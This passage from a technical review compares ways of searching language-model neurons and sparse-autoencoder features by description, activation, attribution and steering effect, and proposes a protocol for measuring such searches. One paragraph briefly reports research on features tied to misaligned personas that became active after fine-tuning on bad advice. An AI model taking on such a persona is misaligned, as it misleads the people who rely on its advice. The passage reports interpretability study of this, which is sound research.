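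Both take far less compute than collecting exemplars from a large body of text. VocabProj doesn't require running the model that contains the feature.

Each description was tested in two ways. In the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. In the output test, a judge read three sets of texts, one written with the described unit strengthened and two with other, randomly chosen units strengthened. The description passed if the judge used it to pick out the described unit's set, which random guessing would do a third of the time.

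Descriptions based on exemplars usually did better on the input test than those based on outputs, and worse on the output test. For SAE features in the main layers of Gemma-2-2B, exemplar descriptions passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 56% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Combining the methods raised scores on both tests by 6–10 points over the best single method.

Transluce's neuron descriptions passed the input test most often, at 90%, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange on the same neurons. The output-based descriptions again did better on the output test. But all methods did worse on the outputs of MLP units than on those of features in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer revises. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that an MLP changes this list only gradually, which would make its units harder to steer with. Output-based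 descriptions may therefore help less with a database of neurons than with one of SAE features.

They also compared exemplar and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 features, using only pairs in which both descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the VocabProj description was a broader version of the exemplar description, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. A search over output descriptions such as VocabProj's would often return the same features as a search over exemplar descriptions, but it would also find some that the exemplar search misses.

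Output descriptions can also cover features that never activate on the sampled text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output descriptions and the promoted tokens to write new prompts for 1,850 such features. The prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features but only 9% of the MLP features. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one other token, so they don't show that these features would be active in normal use.

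The approach works poorly for a feature that tracks, say, a word's position in a sentence, because a list of tokens doesn't describe such a feature well. The descriptions also don't distinguish concepts that a unit promotes from concepts it suppresses, so a search for "war" could return a feature that makes the model avoid the subject.

### Linking the input to the output

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also describe how a feature's input and output are connected. Their system, DAFI, is an AI agent that writes three texts for each feature. For a feature that responds to cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely", one text would describe the cats, one the affectionate words, and one the link between them. The agent runs its own tests and revises the texts for up to ten rounds.

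Unlike the input score in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, the one here is the harmonic mean of the share of matching prompts that activate the feature and the share of closely related but non-matching prompts that don't. The second share penalises overly broad descriptions, which simulation scores rarely do. The output score adds up how much the feature raises the scores of tokens that fit the description, subtracts a penalty for fitting tokens whose scores it lowers, and divides the result by the total amount by which it raises token scores. For example, if a feature raises token scores by 10 points in total, 7 of them on tokens that fit the description, and lowers other fitting tokens by 2 points, its output score is (7 − 2)/10 = 0.5, just enough to pass.

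On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, DAFI scored 91.4% on inputs, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, another agent that describes inputs. DAFI scored 66.7% on outputs, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. The output comparison favours DAFI because it can see its scores and revise until it passes, while TokenChange gets one attempt. The same model also wrote and judged the texts, although a second model agreed with 87% of its pass-or-fail decisions on outputs.

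DAFI uses about 758,000 tokens of language-model text per feature, roughly 157 times as many as TokenChange. Describing 50 million units this way would take about 38 trillion tokens. DAFI makes more sense for checking the few dozen features that a less compute-intensive search returns.

Liu and colleagues then looked at 215 features whose input and output descriptions had both passed. The two descriptions had the same meaning for only 29.3% of these features. For another 63.7%, the meanings were different but related. One of these features responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, and another responds to "alone" and promotes words like "horrible" and "cruel". The remaining 7% had no evident connection between input and output. For example, one feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

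Many of the differences are small, so the 70.7% figure doesn't mean that an ordinary description would mislead a user about that many features. For example, one feature responds to trucks and promotes "freight" and "loading", which might suit a user who wanted more text about trucks. The feature for "alone" would be much more misleading for someone who wanted the model to write about solitude.

### Would searching these descriptions work better?

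The closest thing to a test is an experiment with 500 pairs of concepts and features from AxBench. A language model used DAFI's descriptions and scores for each feature to judge whether strengthening it would produce the concept. Liu and colleagues kept different shares of the pairs, starting with the most promising, and measured the average steering score for each share. Over the whole range of shares, DAFI's selection did 23.2% better than using every pair and 30.5% better than selecting by the output score of Arad and colleagues.

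Together, these two figures imply that selecting by output score did about 6% worse than not selecting. That conflicts with the gains in the two earlier studies, so the output score may be less dependable than they suggest. The new test used one layer of Gemma-2-2B, whereas Arad and colleagues ran their AxBench test on the larger model, and Wang and colleagues used SAEs they had trained themselves.

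DAFI improved the average by 23.2%, but the absolute gain was small, from 0.140 without filtering to about 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2.

More importantly, each feature in this experiment was already paired with a concept. The descriptions helped reject bad matches, but nobody used them to find features for a new query. Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't test this kind of search either. Some of Neuronpedia's newer descriptions already combine exemplars with promoted tokens, and users can search them, but nobody has measured whether the combination improves the results.

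A test could search input descriptions and output descriptions separately for the same list of concepts, retrieving the same number of features per concept from each. Strengthening every retrieved feature would then show which search finds a larger share of features that have the expected effect on the output.

The database in such a test should store descriptions of what activates a feature separately from descriptions of what the feature does to the output. If a single description mentioned both tourism and Malibu, a search for either would return the feature, but the user couldn't tell whether the feature responds to that concept or produces it. Separate entries would let users search the input descriptions to monitor a concept and the output descriptions to steer the model.

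## Searching by activation, attribution or effect, and combining these with descriptions

A search doesn't have to use descriptions. It can rank units by how active they are on texts about the concept, by an estimate of how much they contribute to an output, or by what happens to the output when someone changes them. All of these need more from the user than a word or two, and they need very different amounts of compute. The last column assumes 100 texts and a search over all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B:

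| Ranking by | What the user supplies | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| description | a word or phrase | none |
| activation | texts with and without the concept | 100 |
| attribution | prompts and an output of interest | 100, each with a backward pass to compute gradients |
| effect | prompts and a way to score the answers | about 46 million, switching off one neuron at a time |

### Ranking by activation

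The simplest search by activation uses a single text. Neuronpedia lets a user run any text through a model and lists the features that are most active on it. Its documentation uses a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations* as an example. When the user selects the tokens of the title and sorts the features by their activation on those tokens, the top result is a feature that is active on "Great". One text can't show whether a feature responds to Dickens, to novels or to the word "great", so a better search also needs texts without the concept.

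Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, use a method called ExpertLens to measure how well each neuron detects a concept. For a concept such as "cat", a language model writes 400 sentences, half of them from stories and half factual, and another 1,000 sentences come from the sets for other concepts. ExpertLens ranks all 1,400 sentences by the neuron's activation and scores the neuron by the average precision of that ranking, the same measure as purity in the tests by Puri and colleagues. A neuron whose activation was unrelated to the concept would score about 400/1,400, or 0.29. Neurons above a chosen threshold, from 0.5 to 0.9, count as "experts" on the concept.

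The choice of sentences made little difference to which experts were selected. When Fedzechkina and colleagues repeated the selection in GPT-2 eight times with different sentences, any two sets of experts for a concept shared about 80% of their combined members. Using more than 300 sentences about the concept hardly helped. Using 2,000 sentences about other things instead of 1,000 made the sets less stable at strict thresholds, possibly because a sentence about cats may also mention dogs.

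The sets also seem to reflect meaning. In a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the overlap between two concepts' experts correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of how similar the concepts are. People's ratings correlated with each other at 0.84, while similarity between the model's single-word embeddings correlated with the ratings at 0.25 at most. Of the neurons that were experts on all of dogs, cats, horses and cheetahs, 42% were also experts on "animal". A search for "dog" by activation therefore returns many general animal neurons, and to filter them out the user would need plenty of sentences about other animals among the 1,000.

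A small set of texts can produce false matches because the database is so large. If someone uses ten texts with the concept and ten without, a polarity unrelated to the concept has a 1 in 184,756 chance of being more active on every text with the concept than on any text without it. With 917,504 polarities to choose from, about five would do so by chance. Using more texts solves this problem, but it doesn't help if the two groups also differ in format, length or style. The feature for "quantity fields" that DeLeeuw and colleagues found may have come from such a difference.

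The comparison can also be between two models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes using an SAE with about 2 million features to see what changed when a model was fine-tuned on bad advice. Several features related to misaligned personas became more active, and several related to helpful assistants became less active. Experiments linked both groups causally to the model's behaviour. This method doesn't require a search term such as "misaligned persona", which helps when the user doesn't know what to look for.

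### AI agents that search by writing texts

Tan, He and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind of search, *SAEScientist-Bench*, in which AI agents write the texts. They gave the agents 20 concepts, including Portuguese, cats, tax filing and clinical symptoms. For each concept, the agent had to find the best single feature among the 131,072 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. It could submit up to 64 texts at a time and either ask for the most active features or measure particular ones. It had no access to the internet or to feature descriptions.

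Tan and colleagues then compared the agent's choice with an expert reference, a Neuronpedia feature chosen in advance. They used texts the agent had never seen, including difficult counterexamples such as English texts about Portuguese. There were three scores:

- *Rank* measures how prominent the feature is among all 131,072 on texts about the concept. If the chosen feature's average rank is r and the reference's is r₀, the score is 100 × 2r₀/(r + r₀). A feature with an average rank of 30, against 10 for the reference, would score 50.
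- *Selectivity* is 100 × (2P − 1), where P is the probability that a text about the concept activates the feature more than another text does. Scores below zero count as zero.
- *Steering* measures how much more the concept appears in the model's answers when the feature is strengthened. A judge model rates this from 0 to 4, and the score is the gain over ordinary answers or over answers steered in a random direction, whichever is higher, as a percentage of 4.

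These are the averages for six of the ten agents, over three attempts at each concept:

| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert reference | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
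| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The best agent scored 92.91 on selectivity, close to the reference's 98.92. On steering, the best agent score was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the reference. These steering scores correspond to gains of about 1.3 and 2.3 points on the judge's scale.

Tan and colleagues conclude that agents are much worse at finding features that cause an effect. But the search tool only reported activations, so the agents couldn't try steering before choosing features. Some of the reference features, such as the one for cats, came from public collections of features already known to steer well. The gap is therefore better evidence about choosing features by activation than about the agents' ability to run experiments.

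The results for Portuguese show how badly prominence can predict steering:

| Chosen by | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (same feature as the reference) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1 | 41.7 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's feature was much less active on Portuguese than the reference was, yet it made the model write Portuguese slightly more reliably. A search that sorted by activation would have ranked it far down the list. Claude Opus 5's choice was a mistake. In its own tests, the feature was more active on the English translation of a sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81).

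The agents were also sometimes careful to test a feature on text without the concept. Claude Opus 5 found a feature with an activation of 33 on sentences about cats, but rejected it after getting activations of 44 on "copycat killer" and 25 on "catalytic converter". GLM-5.2 ran a similar check on its feature for clinical symptoms and got an activation of 70 on a medical history with no symptoms in it, but dismissed the result as negligible and submitted the feature anyway.

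This kind of search takes little effort by the field's standards. Kimi K3 wrote roughly 39 texts per concept and tested 32 features, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 texts. Tan and colleagues didn't test whether the same agents would find better features, or find them sooner, if they could also search Neuronpedia's descriptions, though this would be easy to do.

### Ranking by attribution

If the aim is to change an output, it makes sense to start from that output. OpenAI's researchers made this move: after comparing activations in earlier work, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, turned to attribution. Transluce's Monitor offers it too. For a neuron with activation a and an output token with probability p, Monitor's formula is

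attribution = a × ∂(log p)/∂a

This product of activation and gradient estimates how much log p would fall if the neuron's activation were set to zero. The estimate is exact only if log p changes linearly between the current activation and zero, which it often doesn't.

Suppose a model is choosing between "9.8" and "9.11", and one neuron adds twice its activation to the score of "9.8". Nothing else affects the choice. If the activation is 2, "9.8" is ahead by 4 points, so

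p = 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.982

The gradient of log p is 2 × (1 − p) ≈ 0.036, so the attribution is 2 × 0.036 ≈ 0.07. But switching the neuron off makes the scores equal, so p drops to 0.5 and log p falls by 0.675. The estimate is too small by a factor of nine, even though this neuron is the only reason for the answer. The model is already almost certain, so a slight change in the activation makes hardly any difference.

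One way to reduce this error is to use the token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. In the example, the gradient of the score is 2 and the attribution is 4, which is what the neuron contributed. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, uses the token's score minus the average score of all tokens, so that features that raise every token's score don't rank high. Goodfire avoided log-probabilities for another reason. Log-probabilities give credit both to features that promote the chosen token and to features that suppress its rivals, which made the results confusing to interpret. The drawback of using scores is that a neuron that makes the model answer "9.8" by suppressing "9.11" would get almost no credit.

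*Integrated gradients* instead averages the gradient over several points between zero and the actual activation. In the example, ten evenly spaced points give an attribution of 0.58, much closer to 0.675, but require ten backward passes. RelP, the method Arora and colleagues use, requires only one. It holds the nonlinear parts of the model, such as the attention weights, at their values for the current prompt, which makes the rest of the calculation linear.

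The two methods can agree closely. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used RelP to choose 1,024 candidate neurons in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, then tested them by intervention and kept 18. All 18 ranked in the top 35 by both RelP and integrated gradients, and the two rankings shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test only a short list. But the 18 came from RelP's own candidates, so we can't tell from this study how many important neurons RelP ranked too low.

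Attribution can find units that a description search would miss. Goodfire found that many of the most influential features were active on punctuation, special tokens and other turning points in an answer. These features probably stored information about the surrounding text, but the explainer tended to describe the token itself. A user searching for that information would not find a feature described as "commas".

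A high attribution doesn't guarantee that changing a feature will change the output. Some of Goodfire's features had reliable effects, while others that looked very similar had little or none. Goodfire also noticed groups of features that respond to much the same inputs. Strengthening one feature in a group was usually enough to bring out a behaviour, but suppressing the behaviour often required changing several. This fits Monitor's defaults of 50 neurons for strengthening a concept and 500 for weakening it.

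### How well the rankings predict effects

Activation and attribution can give quite different rankings. For example, two units might have identical activations on every text collected, while the model uses only the second to produce its answer. Any score based on activations will rank the two equally, and collecting more texts won't help if their activations never differ. Gradient-based attribution can distinguish them because the gradient depends on how the model uses each unit.

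Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this point and test how much it matters. They used SAEs for four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and tasks such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers. They switched off one feature at a time and checked whether the probability of the answer rose or fell as predicted. Predictions from gradients were correct in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe, a simple model fitted to the features' activations.

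The second figure looks worse than it is because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, whereas guessing would be right half the time. Their probe often predicted no change because it read only the last token of the prompt, and many features were active only on earlier tokens. A probe that averaged over all the tokens avoided most of this problem but still overestimated the effects.

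Guo and colleagues also compared ways of choosing up to ten features per task. On new prompts, switching off the features with the highest attributions changed the answers more than switching off those chosen by correlation, by rank tests or by the probe, for every model and task. Attribution also outperformed a more elaborate measure of feature importance in three of the four models. They planned this comparison after seeing their other results, so it deserves a little less weight. It also measures only how much the answers changed, and the features could have affected them for reasons unrelated to the concept a user had in mind.

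The gradient is least useful for strong steering. When Guo and colleagues strengthened a feature by its highest recorded activation, the gradient nearly always predicted the direction of the effect correctly. At five times that amount, its prediction of the effect's size was off by more than half for most features. Attribution can therefore suggest which units to test, but anyone planning to steer strongly has to test them at that strength.

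### The best units don't always make the best set

All the rankings so far score units one at a time. Selecting the top k then assumes that units that work well individually also work well together. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tests this assumption for four rankings based on activation, such as the difference in average activation between two sets of answers. The tasks were making a model's answers more positive, making them less toxic, and controlling which of two conflicting knowledge sources it used.

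As k rose from 100 to 1,500, the success rate rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. The researchers also fixed k at 100, kept the top 50 features, and replaced the other 50 with a random draw from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of the 32 sets made this way did better than the original top 100. That alone is weak evidence, since a few of 32 similar sets would probably do better by chance.

Their remedy gives more reason to believe them. It takes the highest-ranked features, searches a somewhat longer list for others with similar directions, and adds those at a reduced strength proportional to their similarity. This is meant to recover the low-ranked pieces of concepts that the SAE has split. Average success rates rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking, usually by one or two percentage points. The largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3%, and the smallest was 0.02 points.

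A description search could use this idea by adding the nearest neighbours of each result. A feature with a poor description may have nearly the same direction as one with a good description, so this could recover some of the units that the search missed. The method would have to be tested, because neighbours can also be features for closely related concepts.

### Combining descriptions with the other methods

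Descriptions are useful even when you search another way, because a ranked list of unit numbers doesn't mean anything to a person. The main choice is whether to use the descriptions before or after the experiments.

Goodfire's programming interface let users apply descriptions after an initial search. Its contrast() function took two sets of conversations and returned the features that best distinguished them. In the documentation's example, the assistant is formal in one set and talks like a pirate in the other. The user could then pass the features to rerank(), which sorted them by how well their labels matched a query such as "writing style". The query let the user specify which difference mattered, since formal and pirate answers also differ in vocabulary, length and politeness. By default, contrast() returned five features for each set and rerank() returned up to ten, so reranking changed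 the order but removed nothing unless the user requested more features from contrast(). Goodfire deprecated the interface in February 2026.

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026), a person does the second step. To find out what makes a speaker at a city council meeting sound civil, for example, the researchers took speeches already labelled as civil or uncivil and kept the 16 to 256 features whose average activation differed most between the two groups. They then trained classifiers that use as few of those features as possible, and gave the highest rank to features that the classifiers relied on consistently. Finally, they read the features' Neuronpedia descriptions and chose the ones that would make an interesting hypothesis. Some descriptions were of particular turns of phrase and others of whole topics.

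They then steered a model with each chosen feature and scored the result on whether the feature's presence rose steadily with steering strength and whether the text stayed coherent. Features from the middle layers did best. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score was 3.38 at layer 15, compared with 1.91 at layer 7 and 1.98 at layer 23. But they measured a feature's presence by how closely the model's activations pointed in the feature's direction, and steering adds that same direction. A high score therefore doesn't show that a reader would notice the concept in the text.

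Arora and colleagues combine attribution, descriptions and steering in a study of how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Attribution selected 257 neurons. They read the descriptions and kept 23 neurons that seemed meaningful, in six groups such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer.

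They also tested a single neuron, described as responding to the word "is" in connection with state capitals. Changing its strength alone made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 questions about state capitals.

This is better evidence for descriptions than most of the experiments in earlier sections, because a person used descriptions to predict effects and was mostly right. But the neurons had already been filtered by attribution, so the result doesn't show that searching the whole database for "Texas" would have found neurons with the same effect. The other 234 neurons also contributed to the answer, and their descriptions apparently didn't help explain how.

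A user can also work in the opposite order, searching the descriptions first and then testing the results. This suits someone who has a concept in mind but no texts or particular output to start from. They could take the top 500 results, measure their activations on a few hundred texts with and without the concept, and drop those that don't respond to it. Running the model once per text measures all 500 units. Attribution on some relevant prompts would then show which of the remaining units are likely to affect the answer, and the user could test the last few dozen by strengthening them or switching them off.

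The activation test and the effect test can both confirm a description. Ronge and colleagues found a Llama feature for regret, mourning and sadness that was active on texts that fit this description and pushed the model towards negative emotions whatever the tone of the prompt. They also found many features for which neither test's results matched the description. Testing removes such features from the search results, but it can't recover a unit that the search missed because of its description. To find those units, the user has to start from activation or attribution.

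Testing effects is best left until the list of features is short. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (*Look Before You Steer*, 2026) searched for features that make a model refuse harmful requests, without using descriptions. They kept the 300 features whose activity differed most between harmful and neutral prompts, then removed those that hardly changed the model's output. This left 75 to 113 features for the Gemma and Qwen models but all 300 for Llama, so the filter may have been too lenient there. Finally, they steered with each remaining feature at eight strengths on 100 prompts, which took 800 answers per feature, to find the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

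The strength a feature needed depended heavily on the layer. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 73 of the 75 features reached the target, but 46 of the 100 in layer 36 didn't, even at the highest strength. A user who tried a single moderate strength could easily have concluded that those features had no effect. Features whose directions lay close to many others tended to need less strength, though the relationship was moderate at best, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in one layer and about −0.2 in Llama. A user can check how close the directions are from the SAE's weights before running anything.

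### A protocol for measuring description search

No published study appears to have measured the precision and recall of a description search against units chosen by their effects. Huang and colleagues came fairly close in 2023, when they compared neurons with matching explanations to random neurons. *SAEScientist-Bench* has much of what such a study would need, including frozen test texts, hidden reference features and a random direction as a control. But it has only one reference feature per concept, which isn't enough to judge a search that returns 500 neurons.

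A suitable test would have five parts.

Before any searches are run, people who haven't seen the database choose perhaps 50 concepts and write several queries for each, such as "bible verses", "scripture" and "quotations from the Bible". Fixing the queries in advance makes it harder to keep trying new ones until one works. Including a few concepts that the model is unlikely to know would show how often the search returns convincing but irrelevant units.

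Searching by effect requires defining an effect for each concept. For Bible verses, this could be a fall in the model's accuracy at naming the book a verse comes from. To count as relevant, a neuron should affect accuracy on these questions more than on unrelated ones. Researchers have to decide in advance how large the effect must be.

The reference set can be built by intervention. Switching off each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B in turn on 100 prompts would take 46 million runs per concept. Testing a smaller pool takes fewer runs. The pool combines the top results from searches by description, activation and attribution with a random sample of the remaining neurons. People who evaluate web search engines use similar pools because nobody can judge every page on the web.

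The random sample is essential because the pool may miss relevant neurons. Suppose the pool has 3,000 neurons, 80 of them are relevant, and the description search found 20 of those. Recall seems to be 20/80, or 25%. Suppose we also test 2,000 of the remaining 455,752 neurons and none is relevant. We can then be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 2,000 of the remaining neurons are relevant. There could still be up to about 680 more, so recall could be as low as 20/760, or 2.6%. Testing 17,000 without finding any would reduce the limit to about 80 more, and recall would then be at least 12.5%. That would take 1.7 million runs, which is feasible for a model of this size.

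False alarms matter just as much when relevant neurons are so rare. If the test wrongly passes 1 irrelevant neuron in 1,000, the sample of 17,000 would contain about 17 false alarms, and the estimate of relevant neurons in the whole model would be about 450 too high. Every neuron that passes should therefore have to pass again on new prompts.

**Report several values of k.** These invented results assume 80 relevant neurons in total:

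| k | Relevant neurons found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 36 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

A search like this would be good enough for finding a neuron or two to experiment with, since four of the first ten work. It would be a poor basis for removing the concept, because it misses more than half of the relevant neurons even at k = 500. As a baseline, picking neurons at random would give a precision of about 0.0002. A harder baseline would be neurons from the same layers that are equally active on the prompts. Searches by activation and attribution should go through the same test.

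The researchers should also switch off all k retrieved neurons together, because testing neurons one at a time can miss those that compensate for one another. If this lowers accuracy on Bible verses by 10 points, and switching off the k neurons with the highest attributions lowers it by 40, the retrieved set has only a quarter of the effect of the other set.
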